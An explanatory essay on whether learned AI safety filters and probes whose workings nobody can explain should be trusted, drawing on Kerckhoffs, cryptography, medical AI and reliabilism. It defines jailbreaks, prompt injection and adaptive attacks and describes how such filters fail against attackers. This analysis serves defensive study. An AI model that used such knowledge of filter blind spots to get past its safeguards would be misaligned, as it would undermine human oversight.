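# Should AI safety mechanisms be trusted when nobody understands how they work?

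## Learned safeguards, and two ways of not knowing how they work

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to produce text by training on a huge body of writing. Companies also train these chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making chemical weapons. Persistent users can often get around that training, so companies add screening programs as further safeguards. These programs check what users type and what the chatbot answers, and can end a conversation early.

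Many of these programs are trained models too. They learned to sort harmful messages from harmless ones by training on examples, rather than following a rule that someone wrote. A learned safeguard can have an excellent record even though its designers cannot say how it classifies a message. Security researchers and AI developers disagree about whether anyone should rely on such a safeguard.

### How a text classifier is made

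A classifier is a model that sorts text into classes, such as allowed and blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic makes one. The team started with rules written in ordinary language, some listing what to allow (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and others what to block (such as acquiring restricted chemicals). The rules are used to generate examples, and never run as a program. Anthropic gave them to a language model that had not been trained to refuse requests, and this model wrote requests and answers of both kinds, each labeled harmful or harmless. The team translated and paraphrased these to produce more examples, added imitations of known attacks, and mixed in large pools of harmless text.

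Training then adjusts the numbers inside an existing language model, called its weights, of which there are often billions. For each example, the model outputs a number p between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the text is harmful. A formula called the loss measures how far p is from the label. The loss is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so a harmful text adds about 0.1 to the total if p = 0.9 and 2.3 if p = 0.1. An algorithm repeatedly changes every weight slightly to reduce the total loss across all the examples, and nobody specifies which words or ideas should affect p.

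The finished classifier outputs only a score. Anthropic's version recomputes the score after every token (a word or piece of a word) of the chatbot's answer and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. People choose that threshold, and a lower one catches more harm but also blocks more innocent users. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a safeguard flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of harmful cases that it misses.

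An early prototype of Anthropic's classifier, set up to catch as much as possible, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public product. After the team added many more kinds of harmless examples and reset the thresholds, the false positive rate under the same kind of rules fell to about 1.74%. A version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was larger for people with innocent questions about chemistry. Better training can therefore reduce both errors at once, but somebody still has to decide which error to have more of in any given classifier. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a commercial chatbot filter that lets the customer decide. Its "High" setting flags only near-certain violations, while "Low and above" flags the slightest sign of one and brings a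 high risk of blocking harmless content.

### How a probe differs

Anthropic's classifiers are language models that run beside the chatbot, and the chemical-weapons version added 23.7% to the cost of computing each answer. A probe costs far less because it reuses work that the chatbot does anyway. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at every token, called activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, defined a probe as a small model trained on these internal numbers. In the simplest kind, the linear probe, each activation x has a weight w of its own, and the score is a plain sum:

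score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

Training sets the weights and the constant b from labeled examples, much as it does for a larger classifier, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on all layers of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a small separate language model needs some 8 billion. In the system they built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores. During a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on January 1, 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Google has also put probes into the public versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

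### Why nobody can state the rule

The people who build these systems can inspect all the examples, the training code and every weight. The linear probe in the cost example consists entirely of roughly 188,000 numbers, but its builders cannot translate them into a rule such as "block the text if it names a restricted chemical and explains how to obtain it". The weights multiply activations, and nobody assigned meanings to the activations either, because they also came out of training.

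The designers, Cunningham and colleagues, found that a probe and a classifier worked better together than two classifiers did. Their explanation was that the probe "appears to leverage signals" that complement those behind the classifier's score. They inferred this without identifying the signals, by comparing scores on a set of attacks and finding that the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than the two classifiers did.

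Reading a learned safeguard's written rules is not enough to know how it works, because the rules record what the designers wanted and training may have produced something else. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on detectors that companies use to check text against regulations. In one example, a firm keeps personal data for four hundred days when a rule requires deletion within ninety. A detector correctly flags the case, but it also flags the identical case after the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. Across all the fast detectors they tried, deleting, shuffling or swapping the rule left accuracy unchanged.

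Some of that is unsurprising, because several of the detectors use fixed categories and never receive the rule as input. Latent Policy Guard is more informative because it does receive the rule. It cited the position of the right clause 91 to 95% of the time, yet its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the conduct. So even a correct citation may have had little to do with how the model reached its verdict. The result does not necessarily apply to a weapons classifier, and models that reasoned step by step did not have the problem. Still, the accuracy figures would not have revealed the fault.

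### Undisclosed is not the same as unexplained

A safety mechanism is *unexplained* when nobody, including its designers, can say how it reaches its decisions. This is easy to confuse with *undisclosed*, which means its designers know how it works but keep that from outsiders.

Encryption provides clear examples of mechanisms that somebody understands. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher used worldwide, is public in every detail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology selected it in October 2000, invited public comment on a draft and published the standard in November 2001. *The Wide Trail Design Strategy* (Daemen and Rijmen, 2001), by the cipher's designers, explains the reasons for its structure and proves bounds on its resistance to two known methods of attack. TEA1, a cipher in the radio standard TETRA, was secret until outsiders reverse engineered it for *All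 cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), the first public in-depth analysis of that standard. Its makers, however, had always known what they were building. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the standards body's representative said that the TETRA ciphers "were all designed for specific purposes".

Learned safeguards come in public and secret versions too. Anyone can download Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small classifier that flags attacks on chatbots. In Meta's demonstration, a friendly greeting scores 0.001 and a crude attack scores 1.000. The larger version has 86 million weights, all open to inspection, but inspecting them does not explain either score. Google Cloud describes what each Model Armor filter should catch and how to set it, but not the underlying models. Outsiders cannot check whether Google's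 engineers could explain those models, but if they are trained classifiers like Meta's, the engineers cannot explain them.

| | Designers can explain it | Nobody can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | AES: design and reasons both public | Llama Prompt Guard 2: weights public, rule unknown |
| **Undisclosed** | TEA1: secret for decades, known to its designers | Model Armor: models secret, rule presumably unknown even to Google |

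If someone chooses to keep a safeguard's workings secret, a leak, a court order or a determined researcher can reveal them. None of these would explain how Prompt Guard works, because nobody has that explanation.

### Understanding, verifying and trusting

Understanding a mechanism means knowing how it gets from input to verdict, well enough to predict its verdict in an untried case. Verifying it means establishing, by proof or testing, that it has a stated property. Either is possible without the other. Anthropic measured what share of 5,000 real conversations its classifier refused, without needing to know how it scored any of them. A thorough understanding of AES does not verify a particular product that claims to use it, so NIST set up a program to test such products. In trials by Sharma and colleagues, a mistake in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after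 the classifier had flagged it. Understanding the classifier would not have revealed that mistake, because it lay outside the classifier.

Trusting a mechanism means deciding to rely on it for some purpose, and that decision depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. A company could sensibly trust a filter to keep swearing out of a homework app but not to block requests for help making nerve agents.

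### Accidents, attacks and how to measure them

Safeguards can fail even when nobody is attacking them. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, partly because averaging over a long document diluted a brief harmful passage. They largely fixed this problem with a design that picks out the highest-scoring tokens instead. But they report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

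A filter can fail far more often against an attacker than its failure rate on random requests suggests. Suppose it misses one in a thousand harmful requests when they arrive at random. An attacker who finds a wording that gets through can use it every time.

Two kinds of attack matter most here. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is the user. Sharma and colleagues reserve *universal jailbreak* for a strategy that works on the vast majority of requests in a field, which a novice would need for a project with many steps. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system processes, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. Some authors use the term more broadly, and NIST (2025) calls this version *indirect prompt injection* in its taxonomy of attacks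 on machine learning.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. Those with *white-box* access can see the model's internals and, in NIST's strict definition, its training data. *Black-box* attackers can send inputs and observe answers, but know little or nothing else. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. Researchers run white-box tests, which assume an unusually well-informed attacker, to learn how a system holds up in the worst case.

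A *static test* runs a safeguard against a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. An *adaptive attack* is designed for a particular defense. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) says that fixed attacks give a useful baseline but often fail to account for what a resourceful attacker would do after learning of the defense. *Red teaming* means hiring or inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

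The usual measure for all such tests is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two can differ greatly, so it helps to know which one a figure refers to. If an attacker tries each of ten forbidden questions a hundred times and succeeds once with each, the success rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by cases.

### Three views

Some people think nobody should rely on a safeguard until someone understands it. This view draws on cryptographers' long distrust of security that depends on hidden workings, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces back to the nineteenth century. Others think a good record under hard testing is enough, and according to NIST, many AI defenses are already adopted "because they appear to work in practice". A middle position is to use an unexplained safeguard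 as one layer among several. Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover.

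## The view that a safeguard must be understood before it is trusted

The case for this view starts with military ciphers. In 1883 the French army encrypted messages with a code dictionary, a book that listed numbers to use in place of words and phrases. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, thought this was a mistake because the army could safely give the book only to its commanders in chief. If too many people carried it, the enemy might capture a copy in any engagement.

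In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This applies to the tables, dictionaries and machines, but not to the key, the short piece of information that the correspondents agree on. The third is that people must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

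Cryptographers now call the second requirement *Kerckhoffs's principle*. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people often forget that it depends on the third. An army that loses a cipher machine can keep using the same design only if it can change the key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes from the two requirements that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

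Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), turned the principle into a mathematical assumption. He defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, with a key that determines which one the sender applies to a message. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family and the probability of each key, but not the key the sender chose. A family with only one member therefore gives no secrecy, since the enemy can reverse it. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has a family of 26! transformations, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Shannon called his assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and thought it realistic in the long run because people should expect an enemy to discover their system eventually.

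Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, went further and argued that the design of a security mechanism should not be secret, a rule they called *open design*. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and skeptical users can check that it is good enough for their purposes. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

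The need to understand a safeguard comes from a different principle of Saltzer and Schroeder's, *economy of mechanism*, which is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use does not reveal security flaws, because ordinary users do not try to break in, so somebody has to inspect the software line by line. That only works if the design is small enough to follow. A learned classifier with billions of weights fails this requirement even if every weight is public.

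Saltzer and Schroeder also preferred mechanisms that list what to permit over mechanisms that list what to refuse. When the second kind fails, it tends to let through things it should have refused, and nobody notices. Most chatbot filters are of this second kind. Their operators may hear from innocent users who are blocked, but not from attackers who get through.

### Hidden designs and hidden flaws

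Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder. If a team builds a system with the best available protections and then keeps the design secret, attackers must first figure out how it works. Saltzer and Schroeder recorded a similar argument from people used to military security, who agreed that a mechanism should not depend on secrecy but wanted to keep it secret anyway, so that attacks would take more effort and be easier to detect. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives some experimental support for a narrow version of this argument. In its tests on image classifiers, attackers could benefit from knowing whether a model had a defense at all.

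Hall and colleagues object to relying on secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, so a company that has heard of no attacks may feel safer than it is. Secrecy also keeps out the people who would find the flaw. When NIST chooses a new cipher, it requires a full public description of every candidate and invites outsiders to attack them. However, Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

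The main example given for this view is anonymized data. Organizations published census records, Netflix viewing histories and student records, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Researchers then identified people in such data. Others had voiced doubts years earlier, but organizations took the risk seriously only after they saw working attacks, and by then nobody could take the data back.

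*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) argues that the reasons for openness come from economics and human behavior rather than computer science. Vendors have business reasons to keep their flaws and designs private, and AI companies now give similar reasons for keeping their models secret. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from the experience of computer security that secrecy will not work for AI.

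This argument about undisclosed mechanisms partly applies to learned safeguards, even though nobody is hiding how they work. An outsider checking a secret cipher can only try inputs and see what happens, because the design is hidden. The designer of a learned classifier has to do the same, because they can see the whole classifier but cannot understand how it works.

### Saying what a safeguard does not cover

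Hall and colleagues also want AI developers to provide *negative guarantees*, which are statements of what a system does not protect against. Security engineers put these in a threat model, a document that sets out what the system guarantees, against which threats and under what conditions. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers have worked more on positive guarantees. They want the specification to have a concise section that lets anyone who thinks of a new threat tell whether the system covers it, rather than just a short list of exclusions.

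Cryptographers can do much of this because they know what a cipher's security depends on. The researchers who broke SIDH, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, knew that SIKE relied on it, so they could announce in the same paper that their attack also broke SIKE, a leading candidate for protecting data against quantum computers. But if someone finds a way past one learned classifier, engineers have to try it on the others to find out whether they are vulnerable too.

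To write a negative guarantee, a designer has to know what the mechanism responds to. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 case involving a model that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model did very well at first, but its performance plummeted when researchers tried it on outside data. It had learned to recognize a particular X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly on high-risk patients. The correct negative guarantee was "does not work on images from other machines", but nobody could have written it before the outside test because nobody knew that the machine mattered.

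Testing can supply some negative guarantees. Google's researchers found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and a developer can include that in a specification. But a list compiled this way contains only failures already found. Users cannot determine from it whether a new kind of attack will work, which is what Hall and colleagues want them to be able to do. They admit that security engineers' lists are incomplete too, so the difference is one of degree.

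### What a defense may keep secret

Kerckhoffs's principle does allow one secret, the key. Someone might therefore defend an unexplained classifier by treating its unknown rule as a kind of key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a way to check this. They were writing about defenses against adversarial examples, inputs that someone has designed to make a model give wrong answers. Researchers who test such a defense should assume that the attacker knows everything about how it works, except perhaps a small secret. That secret should generally have two properties:

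1. It is easy to replace. If it leaks, the defender has an efficient way to generate a new one.
2. Nobody can extract it. An attacker who sends queries to the system learns nothing about it.

Random numbers drawn each time the model runs qualify, but a fixed set that the defender always adds to the output does not, because anyone who compares the actual output with the expected one can work out the numbers.

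A classifier's unknown rule fails the first condition. A computer can generate a new AES key almost instantly, but a company that wants a new rule has to train another classifier. Even then, the company cannot tell whether the new rule differs from the old one where it matters. Papernot (2018) reports in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that different models often make many of the same errors, so an attack on one is likely to work on another. Everyone who uses a given classifier also faces the same rule, so it is more like Shannon's family of one than a cipher with a key.

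The rule fails the second condition too. A filter has to give verdicts to be useful, and each verdict reveals a little about how it sorts messages. Papernot notes that attackers with only black-box access can use a model's answers to build an approximate copy and then study the copy. An insider may also leak the original.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because Carlini and colleagues meant values that a designer hides on purpose, and a company does not have to claim that its filter works because nobody understands it. But a filter with blind spots only protects against attackers who have not found them, so its security depends on the blind spots staying secret, and the company does not know where they are either. A company can at least replace a key that leaks, but it may not learn about a blind spot in its filter until someone has used it.

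### Interpretable models and looking inside

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reached a similar conclusion from the use of models in courts and hospitals, where mistakes matter even if nobody is attacking the system. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" for models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend or that a company keeps secret. She wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use *interpretable* models instead, whose form is simple enough for users to follow.

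Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin says that a model with three if-then rules, which use only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. With 130 entries per survey, if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of surveys (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know the program leaves it out. A three-rule model would make the omission obvious.

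Many researchers would rather keep the black box and train a second model to explain it. Rudin thinks this cannot work in general. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, it would be an interpretable model and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10% of the time, and users cannot tell when. Even an explanation that matches every output may give the wrong reasons. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS using race, among other things, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

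Rudin's alternative may not be available for chatbot filters. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth mainly for structured data, such as tables whose columns each mean something, and chat messages don't come in that form. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, and the main gains came when engineers could interpret the results and correct the data. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy for images, though she thinks designers can make even those models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. *No silver bullet* reports that people often cannot find a correct and concise explanation even by inspecting an interpretable model, though a computer can find one efficiently, at least for decision trees and lists of rules.

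In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that researchers will learn to understand how complicated models work. He argues that developers struggle to rule out harmful behavior because they cannot predict what a model will do from its inner workings. He says safeguards have the same problem, because there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks and developers can currently discover one only by trying it. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He expected very powerful systems within a few years, and wrote that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

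Amodei treats understanding as a goal to reach before AI becomes much more powerful, which is a weaker demand than Rudin's. He did not conclude that companies should stop using what they cannot explain, and his own company, Anthropic, relies on learned classifiers. His goal was for Anthropic's methods to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He also opposed, for the time being, any law making companies examine their models this way, because it was unclear what such a law should require.

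### Did Kerckhoffs ask for understanding?

One objection is that the cryptographers asked for openness, which a learned safeguard can provide. Anyone can download Llama Prompt Guard 2, so Meta is not relying on a secret design. If the classifier keeps catching attacks after publication, it arguably meets Kerckhoffs's second requirement, even if nobody can explain how it works.

But Kerckhoffs wanted more than publication. He urged the French army to accept only a method that it could teach openly in its military schools. He also wanted officers to study how to break ciphers, because only then would they avoid the blunders that give away the key to even the best ones. He thought France had poor ciphers partly because nobody was seriously trying to break them, and he was amazed that professors recommended systems that a codebreaker with a little experience could solve in under an hour. Saltzer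 and Schroeder likewise valued openness because reviewers and users could learn from what they read. Reviewers and users can learn much less from 86 million published weights that nobody has explained.

The objection is still partly right. Publication helps even when nobody can understand the mechanism, because outsiders can attack it with full access and report what they find. Kerckhoffs exposed weak ciphers by showing how to break them. He asked only that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, since he thought a mathematically unbreakable one was impossible under his other conditions. His article supports letting experts attack a mechanism more than it supports banning every mechanism they cannot explain.

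Hall and colleagues also point out that AI differs from ciphers because full disclosure can make an AI system less useful. Designers train many AI systems to score well on some measure, and people who know the measure can game it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research. This weakens the case for publishing every detail of a filter, but not the case for its designers knowing how it works.

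### Safeguards that already prevent harm

Another objection is that a strict rule would remove safeguards that work. If a filter stops most requests for help with chemical weapons, switching it off until someone can explain it would let those requests through. Doctors face a similar choice. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* contrasts Rudin's position with that of Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

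A filter's good average performance is less reassuring against an attacker, who, unlike a disease, looks for the cases the filter gets wrong. Such a filter can also do harm indirectly, if a company releases a more dangerous model because it trusts the filter to contain the model. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating narrowly on protection mechanisms may lead to "false confidence in the system as a whole".

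This reply is convincing about companies that take new risks because they have a filter. But it gives no reason to remove a filter from a model that the company would have released anyway, as long as the filter does not block too many innocent users. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves called their principles warnings rather than absolute rules. They said that designers who violate one should review the design carefully until they have accounted for the trouble or found it unimportant. The designers of a learned safeguard cannot do that review by reading the mechanism, so they need other evidence that it works.

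## The view that a good record is enough

The simplest evidence of this kind is a safeguard's record so far. Some people think a good record can be enough by itself. Their best examples come from medicine, where doctors have often relied on treatments that nobody could explain.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors prescribed it for pain and fever because patients felt better, but nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. A doctor who had refused to prescribe unexplained drugs during those 72 years would have left patients in pain for no good reason. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilize mood for more than half a century, and they are still unsure why it works.

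The philosopher Alex John London used these two drugs in 2019 to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Medical theories are much less complete, so a careful trial is often better evidence than the theory behind the treatment. For many years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group, and the trial stopped early.

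London concluded that a hospital harms patients if it chooses a less accurate model just because the model is simpler. But he wanted a lot of evidence that a model is accurate. He argued that regulators should limit each model to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular uses. He also wanted developers to look for the conditions in which a model fails, compare it with current practice in trials, and keep checking it after release.

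Critics of this view often bring up a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the data, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed care could have turned away people in great danger. London replied that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. That is fair, but somebody has to notice that the question is different. The researchers noticed because they could read the rule about asthma in a simpler model trained on the same data.

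In most of London's examples, a doctor also considers the result before anyone acts on it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all unexplained medical AI. Chatbot filters usually act on their own, because nobody has time to read each message before the filter passes or blocks it.

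### What counts as evidence of reliability

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) turned the argument from performance into a general theory called *computational reliabilism*. They were writing about computer simulations, which go through too many steps for any person to check. They borrowed from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example was an espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next will probably be good too. On Durán and Formanek's theory, researchers may believe a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

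Somebody still has to show that it does, and Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
2. Robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one following individual people and the other whole populations, agreed closely on when it would peak. They differed by 5 to 10% on how many people it would infect.
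3. The history of successes and failures with the techniques used.
4. Expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence by itself.

A company can validate a learned filter by comparing its decisions with labels that people have assigned. Verification is less useful because nobody specified what the weights should compute. Agreement between filters is also weaker evidence, since different learned models often make many of the same errors.

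Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medical AI and explained why they think it does not need transparency. Suppose a model diagnoses skin cancer from a photograph, and a second program draws a heat map of the areas that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The doctor has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency moves the problem to another program without solving it.

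This is a good argument against explanations added afterwards, and Rudin makes a similar complaint. But it does not apply to a model that people can read directly, like her three rules for predicting arrests. Computational reliabilism also has a regress, because Durán and Formanek require each method of establishing reliability to be reliable itself, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They list it among the things that can support a model's reliability, and at one point call it necessary, though not sufficient. But in *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they say that their theory does not require anyone to look inside the algorithm.

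The theory is stricter about evidence than the phrase "a good record" suggests. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) says that reliability is a tendency to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, not just a history of having given them. His example is a 2016 neural network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photographs, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. When its makers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took to mean that the original result was not a fluke of training. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing known about these justifies inferring it from a face.

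So even a leading defender of this view wants some explanation of why a model's task makes sense. A chemical-weapons filter meets that requirement more easily than the face classifier, because the words of a request are clearly relevant to whether it is dangerous. The requirement is also much weaker than having to explain how the filter weighs those words.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, add a different condition, that other methods independently check the results. Astronomers who photograph black holes combine sparse data from telescopes around the world, and many images would fit the same data. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can use unexplained learned models to choose among these images, but should trust the results only where such checks exist. In those cases, they see little need to make the models explainable. A company could check its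 filter by having staff read a sample of the messages it passes, though a well-disguised request might fool the staff too.

### Do people get an easier test?

Human reasoning is hidden as well. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. A loan officer may turn someone down because of their clothes and invent other reasons afterwards. Judges try to be impartial, yet research found that prejudicial news coverage affected them about as much as it affected jurors. Society accepts decisions from these people without asking what happened in their brains.

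Zerilli and colleagues therefore object to stricter rules for machines, such as a UK House of Lords committee's 2018 proposal to delay AI systems that substantially affect people's lives until the systems can fully explain their decisions. They think the standard should depend on the stakes. In their view, parole decisions need regular checks of the results, whether a person or a machine makes them, while certification in advance may be enough for ranking web pages. But they accept a higher standard for machines where machines could become much more accurate and fair than people.

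Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that people can inspect and change the design of software, which they cannot easily do with a brain, and that people are more responsible for what they design. In 2018, a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle and an automatic system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply explains little. Investigators had to examine the design to learn that the system relied heavily on one sensor.

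However, people had designed that control system, so investigators could find a design choice behind the failure. A learned filter may contain no such choice. Günther and Kasirzadeh acknowledge part of this problem when they describe a network that recognizes dogs by an arithmetic combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. They say engineers can still explain such a network at the level of its design, but for a filter that may only mean listing the calculations. The Boeing case shows what people lose without an explanation of the design, but it doesn't show that they can get one for every model.

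Hill's reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* seems better for anyone who has to choose between a filter and a human moderator.

Hill points out that human reasoning is hidden but familiar. It changes slowly and works similarly from person to person, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ widely. Managers know roughly how human moderators go wrong, for example through tiredness or prejudice. A learned filter may miss a request that any moderator would catch, and every copy of the filter will miss it too. But moderators cannot read everything people send to a popular chatbot, so the realistic alternative to a filter may be no screening at all.

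### Ciphers are trusted on their record too

Cryptographers provide much of the argument for understanding, but they have never proved that the ciphers in everyday use are hard to break. Shannon did prove that one kind of cipher is unbreakable. If its key is random, as long as the message and used only once, an enemy who intercepts the message learns nothing about its contents. But exchanging such long keys is rarely practical, so everyday ciphers reuse short ones.

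AES with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. To prove AES secure, someone would have to show that no shortcut exists, including shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Its designers proved bounds for only two known methods of attack.

People trust AES mainly because many capable cryptographers have attacked it in public and failed. NIST announced fifteen candidate ciphers in 1998, and researchers spent about two years looking for weaknesses before NIST chose one. They have kept looking since. In 2011 a team published an attack about four times faster than trying every key, which makes no practical difference. Anyone who rejects learned filters just because nobody has proved them secure would have to reject AES as well.

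But this argument concedes a lot to the opposing view. The people who attacked AES had the full design and its designers' reasons for each part, so a failed attack could teach them something general. If cryptographers can show why one method fails against the cipher's structure, they have also ruled out many attacks that nobody has tried. But someone who fails to get past a learned filter learns mostly about the particular messages they sent.

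Cryptographers can also measure how close they are to breaking a cipher. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles the data in ten rounds, and published attacks on seven-round versions are faster than trying every key, so the other three rounds give a rough safety margin. Engineers can weaken a learned filter too, but they have no theory for estimating how far the full version is from failing.

Even an open design and expert attention do not guarantee that a good record will last. Researchers proposed SIDH, the key-exchange method mentioned earlier, in 2011, and others studied it for years before a team broke it in 2022. Its designers could explain how it worked, but neither they nor its early critics had seen the weakness.

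### When an opponent changes the conditions

The main objection to relying on a record is that it describes the past. Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. But *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that many machine learning models did extremely well in training and then failed in use, sometimes because the data had changed. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had done well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

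Attackers look for the cases a filter gets wrong, whereas nobody was trying to make Watson fail, so the filter's owner cannot assume that all else will stay equal.

Antibiotics are the closest medical parallel. A drug can do very well in trials but become much less useful later, because the bacteria that survive it multiply. Doctors understand how penicillin kills bacteria, but resistance to it still developed. Understanding may help design the next drug, but it does not stop bacteria from adapting to the current one.

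People who think a good record is enough can reply that the record should include attempts by determined opponents to defeat the mechanism. This fits Durán's definition, because the appropriate range of cases for a security filter includes such attempts. A year of ordinary traffic provides little evidence that a filter will withstand them, and months of failed attacks by skilled people who know the design and have a good reason to succeed provide much more. AES has that kind of record. Companies have begun to collect similar evidence by paying outsiders to attack their filters.

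The strength of the evidence from failed attacks depends on who attacked, what they knew, how long they tried, and whether the filter has changed since. The AES encryption standard has stayed the same since 2001, so every failed attack since then counts in its favor. But companies retrain their filters and replace the chatbots behind them, sometimes within months. The new filter may have different blind spots, so the company has to have attackers test it again.

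## The view that an unexplained safeguard is useful as one layer

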